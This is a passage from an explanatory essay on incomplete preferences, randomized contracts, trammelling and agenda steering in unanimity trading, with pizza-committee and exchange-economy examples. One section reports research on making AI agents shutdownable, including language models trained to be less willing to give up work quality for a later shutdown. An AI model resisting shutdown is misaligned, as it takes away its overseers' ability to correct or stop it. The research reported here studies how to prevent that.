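| Anchovy | 0.168 | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.168 |
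| Sausage | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.488 |

Suppose only John gives up his veto. The pair then ends with mushroom only in the seven sequences that include mushroom and no other topping except possibly cheese. Another 56 sequences include pepperoni or anchovy but no sausage. In these, the pair keeps whichever of pepperoni and anchovy is offered first, so it ends with each in 28.

If David gives up his veto as well, the pair ends with pepperoni whenever pepperoni is offered and sausage isn't. That happens in 37 sequences, which leaves 19 that end with anchovy, compared with 21 without a contract. If David gives up his veto with probability *q*, the average number of sequences that end with anchovy is 28 − 9*q*, which equals 21 when *q* is 7/9.

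This contract changes the final chances only by moving 0.048 from mushroom to pepperoni. Each diner likes pepperoni one unit more than mushroom, so each one's expected utility rises by 0.048, from 3.024 to 3.072.

With these utilities, the random draw isn't necessary. If David always gave up his veto, his expected utility would still rise by 0.032, and John's would rise by 0.080. But David's gain depends on how much he likes anchovy. If he valued anchovy at 6 and sausage at 7, he would lose 0.016 by always giving up his veto. The randomized contract benefits both diners however strong their tastes are, as long as both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

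### What the draw leaves open

In seven of the nine cases, David and John have a complete ranking after the draw, and the order of offers no longer matters. In the other two, David keeps his veto, and the pair has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. If mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are then offered once each, the pair ends with pepperoni in three of the six possible orders and anchovy in the other three.

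A utility function exists even in those two cases. If cheese is assigned 0, mushroom 1, anchovy and pepperoni 2 each, and sausage 3, the pair accepts a trade exactly when the number rises. Wentworth and Lorell count this as maximizing utility, since they allow a utility maximizer to refuse trades between options with equal numbers. The end state of an agent with a utility function in this sense can still depend on the order of offers.

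The contract makes order matter much less. Without the contract, reordering the three offers could change the result in 30 of the 125 sequences. With it, the number is 18 if David keeps his veto and zero if he doesn't, or four on average.

A small change to the contract removes the remaining dependence on the order of offers. Instead of drawing vetoes, David and John could draw a complete ranking at the start, and this draw would decide what the order of offers would otherwise have decided. Mushroom would always rank below both pepperoni and anchovy. Pepperoni would rank above anchovy with probability 8/9, and anchovy above pepperoni with probability 1/9. The final chances stay exactly the same, because anchovy gets 19 sequences under the first ranking and 37 under the second, for a weighted average of 21.

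### Strong incompleteness

Wentworth and Lorell generalize the example. They call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers some state B to another state A but has no preference between either of them and a third state, C. For David and John, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The argument has two parts:

- If preferences are strongly incomplete, a randomized contract can move some probability from a worse state to a better one.
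- If they are not, a utility function represents them.

Strongly incomplete preferences would then be unstable, because the agent could always gain by signing a contract that filled some of the gaps. This reason to sign contracts would disappear only once the agent had a utility function.

The general contract works the same way as the pizza contract. Adding a preference for C over A makes C more common, and adding a preference for B over C makes it less common. With the right probabilities, these two effects on C cancel out, leaving only a shift from A to B.

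For the other part, suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y but prefers Z to X. It must have a preference between Z and Y, since otherwise X, Z and Y would make its preferences strongly incomplete. It can't prefer Y to Z, because it would then also prefer Y to X. So it prefers Z to Y. By the same reasoning, anything worse than X is also worse than Y. Options that the agent doesn't rank against each other therefore have the same options above and below them, which is Mandler's definition of indifference. One can group these options together, then rank and number the groups.

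This result does not apply to many cases of order dependence. Consider the committee of ten in which each member wants a different topping, and suppose the only options are cheese and the ten single-topping pizzas. The committee prefers each of the ten to cheese but prefers none of them to another, so it is not strongly incomplete. It has a utility function and nothing to gain from a contract of this kind, yet which member gets a topping depends on which pizza is offered first. An agent has an incentive to sign only if it would otherwise miss improvements, and it can be highly order dependent without missing any.

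If the committee shares money, however, it prefers pepperoni plus a dime to pepperoni but cannot rank either against mushroom, so its preferences are strongly incomplete. David and John's preferences would also become strongly incomplete in the two cases out of nine where David keeps his veto, so they would have reason to sign a further contract.

### When the offers don't cooperate

The contract works by holding the chance of the third state fixed, which is not always possible. One commenter considered a pair that can receive only two kinds of offer, mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni. The offers arrive at random times, and on average the first comes once in the trading period and the second three times. To balance these rates, the commenter had John always give up his veto and David give up his with probability 1/3. Even if each offer came once and in the right order, the pair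 would complete the move to pepperoni only a third of the time and would otherwise miss a sure gain.

Wentworth answered that the argument requires only some contract that improves on having none, and that this contract was never meant to be the best possible one. The pair can then look for a better one.

If the pair starts with mushroom, it never ends with anchovy without a contract. Any contract that lets it leave mushroom also creates some chance that no pepperoni offer will follow, so no contract can replace mushroom with pepperoni without adding some chance of anchovy.

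David and John might still sign, but only by weighing gains against losses. John loses one unit by going from mushroom to anchovy and gains two by going on to pepperoni, so he benefits on average if pepperoni follows more than half the time. If David always gives up his veto, pepperoni follows about 75% of the time. If David gives it up with probability 1/3, pepperoni follows about 25% of the time, and John should refuse to sign.

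### Foresight, beliefs and the cost of a deal

*Why Not Subagents?* lists several weaknesses of its own argument. One is that the diners consider only the pizza on offer when they trade, yet when they sign contracts they give up vetoes because of offers that may come later. This combination makes sense if a designer or evolution set the preferences in advance, since either could account for later offers that the agent ignores when it trades.

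The alternative is to let the diners look ahead throughout and value each pizza partly for what they could trade it for. These values change over time. A mushroom pizza that they hold only to swap for sausage loses value as closing time approaches, or when they learn that few people want mushroom. A contract that fixed one ranking for the whole evening would therefore be a poor one, and they would need to agree on a policy for what to do in each situation.

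Beliefs can also prevent agreement. If John expects nobody to offer pepperoni, he expects the contract only to replace his mushroom with anchovy some of the time. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who disagree about the future could use bets or insurance. For example, David could promise John $1.50 if they swap mushroom for anchovy and then have to keep the anchovy. David gains two units from that swap and John loses one, so both would be better off even if John turned out to be right.

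John and David also have to agree on terms. Suppose John always gives up his veto and they negotiate over *q*, the probability that David gives up his. At *q* = 4/9, David gains 0.072 and John gains nothing. At *q* = 1, David gains 0.032 and John gains 0.080. Both benefit anywhere in between, but John prefers a higher *q* and David prefers a lower one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that bargaining could break down and leave the pair with a dominated result.

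The gains may also be too small to justify even a few minutes of negotiation. At *q* = 7/9, each diner gains the equivalent of about five cents if one unit is worth a dollar. One commenter noted that subagents might also dislike making deals or using random draws, in which case they could reasonably prefer to keep their gaps.

The contract must also be binding. If the pair holds mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John has good reason to veto the swap regardless of what he signed, because it would leave him worse off for now. Another reader imagined two castaways who will die unless a boat rescues them, but the boat has room for only one. Tossing a coin for the place would give each a better chance of surviving than leaving it empty, but the reader expected the bargaining to fail and one castaway to kill the other.

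Wentworth and Lorell use their argument to challenge economists, most of whom deny that a representative agent with a single utility function describes real markets. If the veto model fits those markets instead, traders are missing gains, and a third party could earn a fee by arranging the contracts. But the costs above suggest that these gains may be too small or too hard to secure to pay for the work.

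### Does an agent with foresight need the contract?

Thornley, like Petersen, replied that the argument depends on the short-sighted veto rule. An agent that foresees the relevant offers can plan for them without a contract, and an agent that doesn't foresee them won't know it has missed anything. Either way, the agent itself has no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences.

This leaves the far-sighted designer of a short-sighted agent. Thornley argued that filling gaps doesn't always help even then. Suppose the agent has a gap between A and B and will face one of two situations, each with probability 1/2:

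- It chooses between A and B, and can later swap B for A plus a bonus.
- It chooses between A and B, and can later swap A for B plus a bonus.

If the agent picks A with probability *p*, it misses the bonus with probability *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2, which is always 1/2. Making it always prefer A, or always prefer B, would not change this. If the first situation had a probability of 0.6, always choosing B would lower the chance of a miss to 0.4, and giving the agent foresight would lower it to zero.

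Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley proposed that such an agent treat each choice as a lottery over its possible results. For example, trading A for B might lead to A plus a bonus half the time and to B otherwise. The agent may have no preference between this lottery and keeping A, in which case keeping A is not a mistake.

A commenter found this unsatisfying. The lottery never gives anything worse than A and sometimes gives something better, so surely the agent should prefer it. Thornley replied that this principle leads to cyclic preferences. Suppose David and John have a shared purse and apply it to their gap between pepperoni and anchovy:

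- They prefer pepperoni to a coin toss between pepperoni minus a dime and anchovy plus a dime.
- They prefer that coin toss to anchovy.
- They prefer anchovy to a coin toss between anchovy minus a dime and pepperoni plus a dime.
- They prefer that coin toss to pepperoni.

In each comparison, the preferred option gives a better result if the coin lands one way, and there is a gap between the two options' results if it lands the other way. The principle therefore requires all four preferences, which form a cycle. An agent that keeps its gaps has to give up the principle, but someone who finds the principle compelling could instead conclude that the gaps are the problem.

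### Trammelling

A contract fills gaps in an agent's preferences on purpose, but the gaps might also fill gradually without anyone intending it. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule or Dynamic Strong Maximality must not settle for less than it could have had, so each choice across a gap restricts its later choices. The worry that it will eventually act just like an agent with complete preferences is called trammelling. One of Thornley's readers suggested that the Caprice Rule completes preferences lazily, one decision at a time.

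Thornley conceded that this could happen after a wide enough range of choices, but thought it might take very long or never happen. Meanwhile, the agent can swap A for B, swap B back for A, and then refuse to swap A for B plus a dollar, which no complete ranking allows. An agent with a complete ranking would make the first two swaps only if A and B were tied, and would then accept the third.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives limits on trammelling that depend on what the agent knows:

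| What the agent knows about later choices | Does trammelling occur? |
|---|---|
| It has considered all the choices it might face | No |
| Some choices are a surprise, but the options are familiar | No |
| Some choices are a surprise and bring new options | Sometimes, within a limit |

The holiday puzzle illustrates the last row. Suppose you turn down a safari plus fifty dollars and take a scuba holiday instead. You then unexpectedly learn that you can swap the scuba holiday for the safari without the money. You have no preference between these two, but your earlier choice means you must refuse the swap, because you have already turned down a better safari.

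Petersen states the limit by dividing the options into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. However many surprises come, the agent can still pick freely among at least as many options as there are classes. For example, if all your options are safaris and scuba holidays with various sums of money, you never come to rank the best safari against the best scuba holiday.

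The limit doesn't apply to David and John, because their pizzas don't divide into such classes. They can compare sausage with both pepperoni and anchovy, but can't compare pepperoni with anchovy.

Wentworth objected to the first row of the table. An agent that knows its possible choices picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen doesn't count this as trammelling, since the agent could have picked a different plan. Wentworth thinks this only moves all the trammelling to the first moment, and that the agent's actual behaviour afterwards is what matters.

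Petersen replied that carrying out a plan, like any single choice, doesn't reveal a preference. Before the agent chooses, it doesn't mind a change in the probabilities of the options it finds acceptable. Wentworth's and Petersen's accounts both fit this agent. Once it has settled on pepperoni, the order of the remaining offers no longer affects what it ends up with, as Wentworth's account implies. But someone who watched it face the same offers on many evenings would still see it choose pepperoni on some and anchovy on others, as Petersen's account implies.

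Neither side has shown that such an agent would want to keep the gaps in its preferences. Thornley acknowledged that an agent normally resists changes to its preferences because they would lead it to make choices it now considers worse. Filling a gap wouldn't lead to such choices, so the agent may not object if someone offers to fill it.

### The shutdown proposal

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using preference gaps to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. An agent with no preference about when it is shut down has no reason to use resources to change the time, but a contract or trammelling could give it one by removing the gap.

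In the current version, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines a lack of preference as choosing at random, whereas the veto rule keeps the status quo. The agent protects its preference gaps by making plans and sticking to them. In practice, it has a complete ranking of its uncertain options but ignores how likely each shutdown time is.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, and to do their best work in either. In a later version of the paper, they tested whether the models would accept lower-quality work in return for a better chance of a later shutdown. Training reduced the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another.

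Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the problem greatly reduce performance. The trained models did at least as well as the originals for a given shutdown time, but this measure excludes whatever an agent could have achieved by choosing to run longer.

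## What someone who controls the order of offers can achieve

Steering means choosing which offers a unanimity trader receives, and in what order, so that it ends in a particular state. For example, a caterer with too many anchovies can bring David and John an anchovy pizza first, because they won't then swap it for mushroom or pepperoni.

The person who arranges the offers, here called the controller, can't push any subagent below its starting utility, because each subagent can veto any trade that would make it worse off. That rules out a money pump. But the controller decides who gets the gains and, by leaving offers out, whether there are any.

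One measure of the controller's power over a subagent is the range between the worst and best results that the controller can bring about for it:

| What the controller can do | Possible end states | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order all four toppings | Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Order mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, with no sausage to offer | Pepperoni or anchovy | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
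| Order all four toppings and withhold any of them | Any of the five pizzas | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |

By the one-pass theorem, a controller who must make every offer can bring about any undominated improvement by offering it first. When sausage is on the list, there is only one undominated improvement, so the controller can't change the outcome by choosing the order. A controller who can withhold offers can bring about any improvement by offering only that one.

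A controller who wants money gains nothing by splitting one trade into several. Suppose David and John share their money and each values a shared dollar at one unit of utility. They will pay up to $4 to switch directly from cheese to sausage. If the controller sells them mushroom, then pepperoni, then sausage, they will pay at most $1 each time, or $3 in all. The diner who gains less limits the price of each trade, and the sum of these smaller gains can never exceed either diner's total gain.

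### Reaching a chosen point on the contract curve

When goods are divisible, one large offer can move the two traders who start with (3.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 3.6) to any of their possible end states, which give Trader 1 from 1.2 to 2.8 units of each good.

If goods change hands gradually, a trader can stop partway. Suppose the controller wants Trader 1 to end with 1.3 units of each good, which means giving 2.3 units of *x* for 0.9 of *y*. Trader 1 accepts this as a single trade because it raises their utility from 1.44 to 1.69. But if the trade happens a little at a time at the same rate, Trader 1's utility peaks at about 2.09 after they have given 1.29 units of *x*, so they stop there.

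The controller can still reach the target by changing the rate along the way. *Accessibility of Pareto Optima* (Cornet, 2026) gives conditions under which each Pareto optimum that everyone likes at least as much as the start can be reached by some process of trade that never lowers anyone's utility. An earlier version appeared in 2024. Dognini traces work on the question to Schecter in 1977 and Bottazzi in 1994.

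Dognini notes that standard assumptions are enough for exchange between traders. In Dognini's model, utility changes smoothly, rises with more of any good, and is higher for a mixture of two equally good bundles than for either one.

Without the assumption about mixtures, small steps can fail. Suppose Trader 1 has four units of *x* and a utility of *x*² + 2*y*², while Trader 2 has four units of *y* and a utility of 2*x*² + *y*². Swapping everything would raise both utilities from 16 to 32. But halfway through the swap, both would be at 12. Every small trade from the start makes at least one trader worse off, so a controller limited to small trades can't move them from their starting holdings.

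When traders like mixtures, the controller can reach (1.3, 1.3) in two stages. Early trades raise Trader 1's utility to 1.69, its level at the target. After that, each small trade leaves Trader 1 indifferent, so Trader 2 gets the whole gain. Trader 1's holdings move along one indifference curve until they reach the contract curve.

The controller can bring Trader 1 all the way down to 1.2 units of each good by skipping the early trades. Trader 1 gets one-ninth of a unit of *y* for each unit of *x* it gives up at the beginning and almost a whole unit at the end, for an average of one-third. Trader 2's utility rises throughout, from 1.44 to 7.84.

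A similar method works for more than two traders. The controller repeatedly moves everyone's holdings a little towards the target. Because traders like mixtures, a small move towards a bundle at least as good as their own makes them better off. If the move would take someone above their target utility, the controller takes back just enough to keep them at that target and gives it to someone still below theirs.

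Until the goods reach the target allocation, at least one agent has less than its target utility. If every agent had its target utility but some held different bundles from those in the target, an allocation halfway between the current one and the target would be better for those agents and worse for nobody. The target would then not be a Pareto optimum.

Dognini suggests choosing prices so that further trade can always still lead to the exchange rate at the target. This isn't enough in the economy above, because the rate is one for one everywhere on the contract curve. The controller also has to make sure that neither trader gains too much along the way.

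All this assumes that the controller can set the terms of every trade. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) models consumers who respond to one another's proposals at given prices, and gives a numerical example where trade cannot reach a certain Pareto optimum from the initial holdings. In *Discrete Walrasian exchange process* (Bonnisseau and Nguenamadji, 2013), a local market equilibrium determines each trade. The process reaches a Pareto optimum in finitely many steps without lowering anyone's utility, but a controller bound by such a rule would have little influence over which optimum it reaches.

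Someone who can't set the terms of any trade may still control who meets whom. Cassese and Pin study traders who always split their gains equally, and give conditions under which each network of trading links leads to a different final allocation. Under those conditions, whoever chooses the network also determines the final allocation.

### Swapping whole objects

Outcomes can be much harder to steer when goods are indivisible. In a model that Gourvès, Lesca and Wilczynski introduced in 2017, each person has one object and may swap it only with a neighbour in a network, and only if both prefer what they would get. *Good Things Come to Those Who Swap Objects on Paths* (Bentert, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with six people in a ring. Person 1 starts with object 1, person 2 with object 2, and so on.

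Suppose the controller wants person 1 to have object 3. On the short route, person 3 swaps with person 2, who then swaps with person 1. The long route sends object 3 the other way round the ring, with swaps between persons 4 and 3, 3 and 2, 2 and 1, 4 and 5, 5 and 6, and finally 6 and 1.

| Person | Acceptable objects, best first | Object after the short route | Object after the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
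| 1 | 3, 4, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5, 3, 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 6, 3, 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 4, 3, 6 | 6 | 4 |

Both routes give person 1 object 3, but the short one leaves persons 4, 5 and 6 with their last choices. Person 4 wants what person 5 has, person 5 wants what person 6 has, and person 6 wants what person 4 has. No two of them want each other's objects, so they can't swap.

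Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, call an allocation pairwise optimal if no two people can improve on it by exchanging what they hold. The short route ends at an allocation that is pairwise optimal but not Pareto optimal, because a three-way exchange would give persons 4, 5 and 6 their favourites. The one-pass theorem doesn't rule out this result, because each swap depends on what people currently hold.

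Some outcomes are impossible whatever the order of offers. Suppose three people stand in a line and can swap only with their neighbours, and the two at the ends want each other's objects. If the person in the middle already has their favourite object, they will refuse every swap, so the other two can never trade.

The controller can't correct a mistake by sending an object back, because nobody will take back an object they have traded for a better one. An object can therefore cross each link at most once. Each of the *n* people can trade up at most *n* − 1 times, and in every swap two people trade up, so there can be at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 swaps.

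There may still be a huge number of possible sequences. Computer scientists have therefore asked how hard it is to find out whether a given person can ever get a given object:

| Who can swap with whom | Difficulty | Who showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone only with one central person | Efficiently solvable | Gourvès, Lesca and Wilczynski |
| Neighbours in a line | Efficiently solvable | Bentert and colleagues |
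| Neighbours in a branching network without loops | NP-hard | Gourvès, Lesca and Wilczynski |
| Anyone with anyone | NP-hard | Bentert and colleagues |

If a problem is NP-hard, an efficient method for solving every case of it would also efficiently solve a large class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. When anyone can swap with anyone, the problem here is NP-hard even if each person would accept at most three objects in place of their own. If each person would accept at most two, an algorithm by Bentert and colleagues solves the problem quickly on any network.

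The same pattern holds when the links are between objects instead of people, for example if only the occupants of adjoining offices can swap. Li, Plaxton and Sinha (2021), in *Object Allocation Over a Network of Objects*, found that every case known to be easy or hard in the original model has the same status in theirs.

The controller has more possible sequences of swaps to choose from when people like some objects equally. *Object Reachability via Swaps under Strict and Weak Preferences* (2019) also considers swaps that merely leave nobody worse off. Someone who likes several objects equally can then swap one for another, passing objects along to other people, and may take back one they gave away earlier.

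These hardness results offer limited protection against steering. They concern the worst cases among large groups, and for six people a controller can check every sequence by computer. Someone who can propose a complete reallocation in one offer doesn't need to find a sequence. A well-meaning controller can also face a hard problem, because finding a reachable Pareto-optimal allocation is NP-hard in general.

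### Majority rule has no floor

The guarantee that nobody ends below their starting point depends on unanimity. Suppose three people have $30 each and decide by majority vote. Someone who sets the agenda proposes to take everything from one member and give a dollar to each of the others, then does the same to the next member, and then to the last:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Votes in favour |
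|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $30 | $30 | $30 | |
| After one vote | $0 | $31 | $31 | Members 2 and 3 |
| After two votes | $1 | $0 | $32 | Members 1 and 3 |
| After three votes | $2 | $1 | $0 | Members 1 and 2 |

A majority gained from each of the three proposals, but together the proposals left the agenda setter with $87 and everyone else worse off than at the start. Under the veto rule, none of them would pass.

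The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this power is very general. In the basic version of his theorem, policies are points in a space of two or more dimensions, such as levels of tax and defence spending, and each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal. A series of majority votes can then lead from any policy to any other, even one that every voter likes less than the starting policy. The exception, which is rare, is when some policy can survive a vote against every other.

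The theorem assumes that the agenda setter is free to choose the sequence of proposals and that people vote at each step for the option they prefer, without considering later votes. Voters who can see what the sequence will lead to have reason to vote differently.

Requiring a larger majority doesn't restore the guarantee. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller 2015) describes unanimity as the limiting case of supermajority rules, which require a set share of the votes to change the status quo. Suppose ten people have $30 each and nine must agree. The agenda setter can take everything from each member in turn, each time giving the other nine a dollar each. After ten votes, the group has $45 of its original $300, and nobody has more than $9.

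Miller notes that supermajority rules favour the status quo over other options. In an agent that trades only by unanimity, this bias prevents someone who controls the order of offers from causing losses, but it also lets them steer what the agent ends up with. Once David and John accept anchovy, it becomes the status quo and gets the same protection that cheese had.

### Steering a single person

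David alone has a complete ranking, so if he considers every pizza, he will end with his favourite whatever the order of offers. But a controller may be able to influence which pizzas he considers.

Paola Manzini, Marco Mariotti and Christopher Tyson study this kind of control in *Manipulation of Choice Behavior*. In their model, a person first keeps the options that score above some threshold on one scale, then picks the best of them on another. They ask how much control a manipulator gains over the person's choices by setting some parts of this process.

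Suppose the first scale measures how noticeable each pizza is on a menu, and the second measures David's utility. If the controller sets both the noticeability and the threshold, David may consider only one pizza, and it can be any of them.

If the controller sets only the threshold, the choices they can produce depend on which pizzas are most noticeable. Suppose the order from most to least noticeable is mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy, sausage. David picks mushroom if he considers one pizza, pepperoni if he considers two, anchovy if he considers three and sausage if he considers all four, so the controller can produce any choice. If sausage is the most noticeable, David picks it whatever the threshold.

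The controller can steer a committee of David and John by exploiting their disagreement, even though both consider every offer fully. When David chooses alone, the controller instead exploits his limited attention, and he may miss a pizza that he ranks higher than the one he gets.

### What the controller needs

The controller needs little information. The caterer can offer anchovy first without knowing how either diner ranks the other toppings, and this works whenever anchovy is an undominated improvement.

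The controller needs more knowledge to find the most extreme result that a trader will accept, but can get it from refusals. Suppose the controller wants to favour Trader 2 and doesn't know where Trader 1's limit is. The controller can propose that Trader 1 end with 0.9 units of each good, then 1.0, then 1.1, then 1.2. Trader 1 vetoes everything below 1.2 but not 1.2 itself, so the controller finds the limit without losing anything. This works because a trader who follows the veto rule never refuses a small gain in the hope of a larger one.

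If mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are offered in random order, David and John end with anchovy one time in three. A controller who can always make the first offer can guarantee anchovy by offering it first. If a rival always offers mushroom or pepperoni before the controller can act, David and John never end with anchovy.

Withholding an option also gives less control when rivals can offer it. A caterer who keeps sausage off the menu can decide whether the diners end up with anchovy or pepperoni, but only until someone else offers sausage. Both diners will then accept it, whichever topping they have. With divisible goods, a rival who arrives after the traders have reached the contract curve may be too late to change the outcome.

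### Defences and their costs

If David and John can keep all the offers open until the last one arrives, the order no longer matters. They still need some way to choose between pepperoni and anchovy, and they can't use this defence if offers expire.

Walras's price adjustment is a version of the same defence for markets, since nobody trades until prices have settled. But prices may never settle, and finding the equilibrium can take a lot of computation. Cassese and Pin cite Robert Axtell's result that the computation needed for decentralised exchange grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, while for Walrasian models it can grow exponentially in the worst case.

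Refusing the first offer doesn't help David and John if the caterer knows they plan to do so, because the caterer can offer anchovy second. It works better to toss a coin to decide whether to refuse the first offer, and then follow the veto rule. The chance of ending with anchovy is then at most one-half, whatever order the caterer chooses for the three toppings. However, if the caterer makes only one offer, they keep plain cheese half the time.

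If the diners know the whole schedule, each can veto an improvement to wait for a better one. John refuses anchovy when pepperoni is still to come, and David refuses both mushroom and pepperoni when anchovy is the last offer. But if the order is pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, David accepts pepperoni, because John would otherwise veto anchovy to wait for mushroom. Working backwards through all six orders, we find that the diners end with anchovy in the two orders where it comes last and with pepperoni in the other four. A caterer who wants them to end with anchovy therefore offers it last instead of first.

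Foresight also makes false promises effective. If the caterer falsely promises to offer pepperoni after anchovy, John vetoes the anchovy pizza and the pair is left with cheese.

A subagent can fall below its starting utility if it accepts a loss now in return for a gain later. In the pizza committee with a purse, the pepperoni member might agree to swap pepperoni for mushroom because someone has promised to give back pepperoni plus fifteen dollars for the mushroom later. If that offer never comes, the member's utility falls from 1 to 0. The limit on steering applies only while every subagent refuses even temporary losses.

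David and John could agree on a division in advance by drawing a complete ranking at random, as in the modified version of their randomized contract. The order of offers would then make no difference, but the caterer could still withhold whichever option ranked first.

The two traders could likewise agree to accept only an allocation that gives each of them two units of each good. But a controller without rivals can refuse to offer that allocation, leaving both traders at 1.44. Threatening to refuse every other offer helps them only if the controller also loses when they don't trade.

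An equal split of the gains is more flexible than a fixed allocation, but it works only if the traders report their utilities honestly, as Cassese and Pin assume. Otherwise, some of the power that the agreement takes from the controller goes to whichever trader misreports more effectively. For example, if Trader 1 reports only half of every gain, the rule gives Trader 1 about 2.22 units of each good instead of two, because the traders keep trading until Trader 1's reported gain equals Trader 2's real one.

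### Is steering exploitation?

An outsider can take a great deal by steering a unanimity trader, but can never leave the trader worse off than it was. Steering is therefore never exploitation, if exploitation means making someone worse off than they were.

Suppose the controller of the market also trades with the two traders. Trader 1 gives the controller 2.4 units of *x* and gets 0.8 of *y*, and Trader 2 gives 2.4 of *y* and gets 0.8 of *x*. Each trader now has 1.2 units of both goods and the same utility as before, 1.44. The controller has 1.6 units of each good, or 40% of everything in the economy. The controller can make sure that both traders accept by giving each of them a tiny amount more.

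The controller provided a service, since the goods were badly distributed and the traders might not have met otherwise. But if they could have found each other, an even swap would have given each a utility of 4. Whether the controller created the gain or obstructed it depends on whether the traders would have swapped on their own.

An outsider can also profit from the end state without taking part in the trades that lead to it. In Alice and Bob's market, the final price of a pepper can be anything from about 0.72 to 1.40 mushrooms. Someone who plans to sell a few peppers there can get a higher price by arranging the earlier offers so that most of the gains go to Alice, who spends more of her wealth on peppers. The sale is voluntary and benefits whoever buys, but the seller gets almost twice as much as if most of the gains had gone to Bob.

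The subagents themselves may pay to influence the order of offers. Suppose David and John have separate money, each values a dollar at one unit of utility, and the caterer auctions the right to decide whether mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy is offered first. David would pay up to $1 to get anchovy instead of pepperoni, and John would pay up to $2 to prevent that. John wins by bidding just over $1, and the pair gets pepperoni.

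They would have chosen the same pizza if they could pay each other, but here the money goes to the caterer. John's utility is 3 from the pizza minus about 1 for the bribe, so both diners end at about 2. With a random order and no auction, each would have had an average utility of 2.33. The auction therefore leaves both worse off than a random order would, though still about two units better off than with plain cheese.
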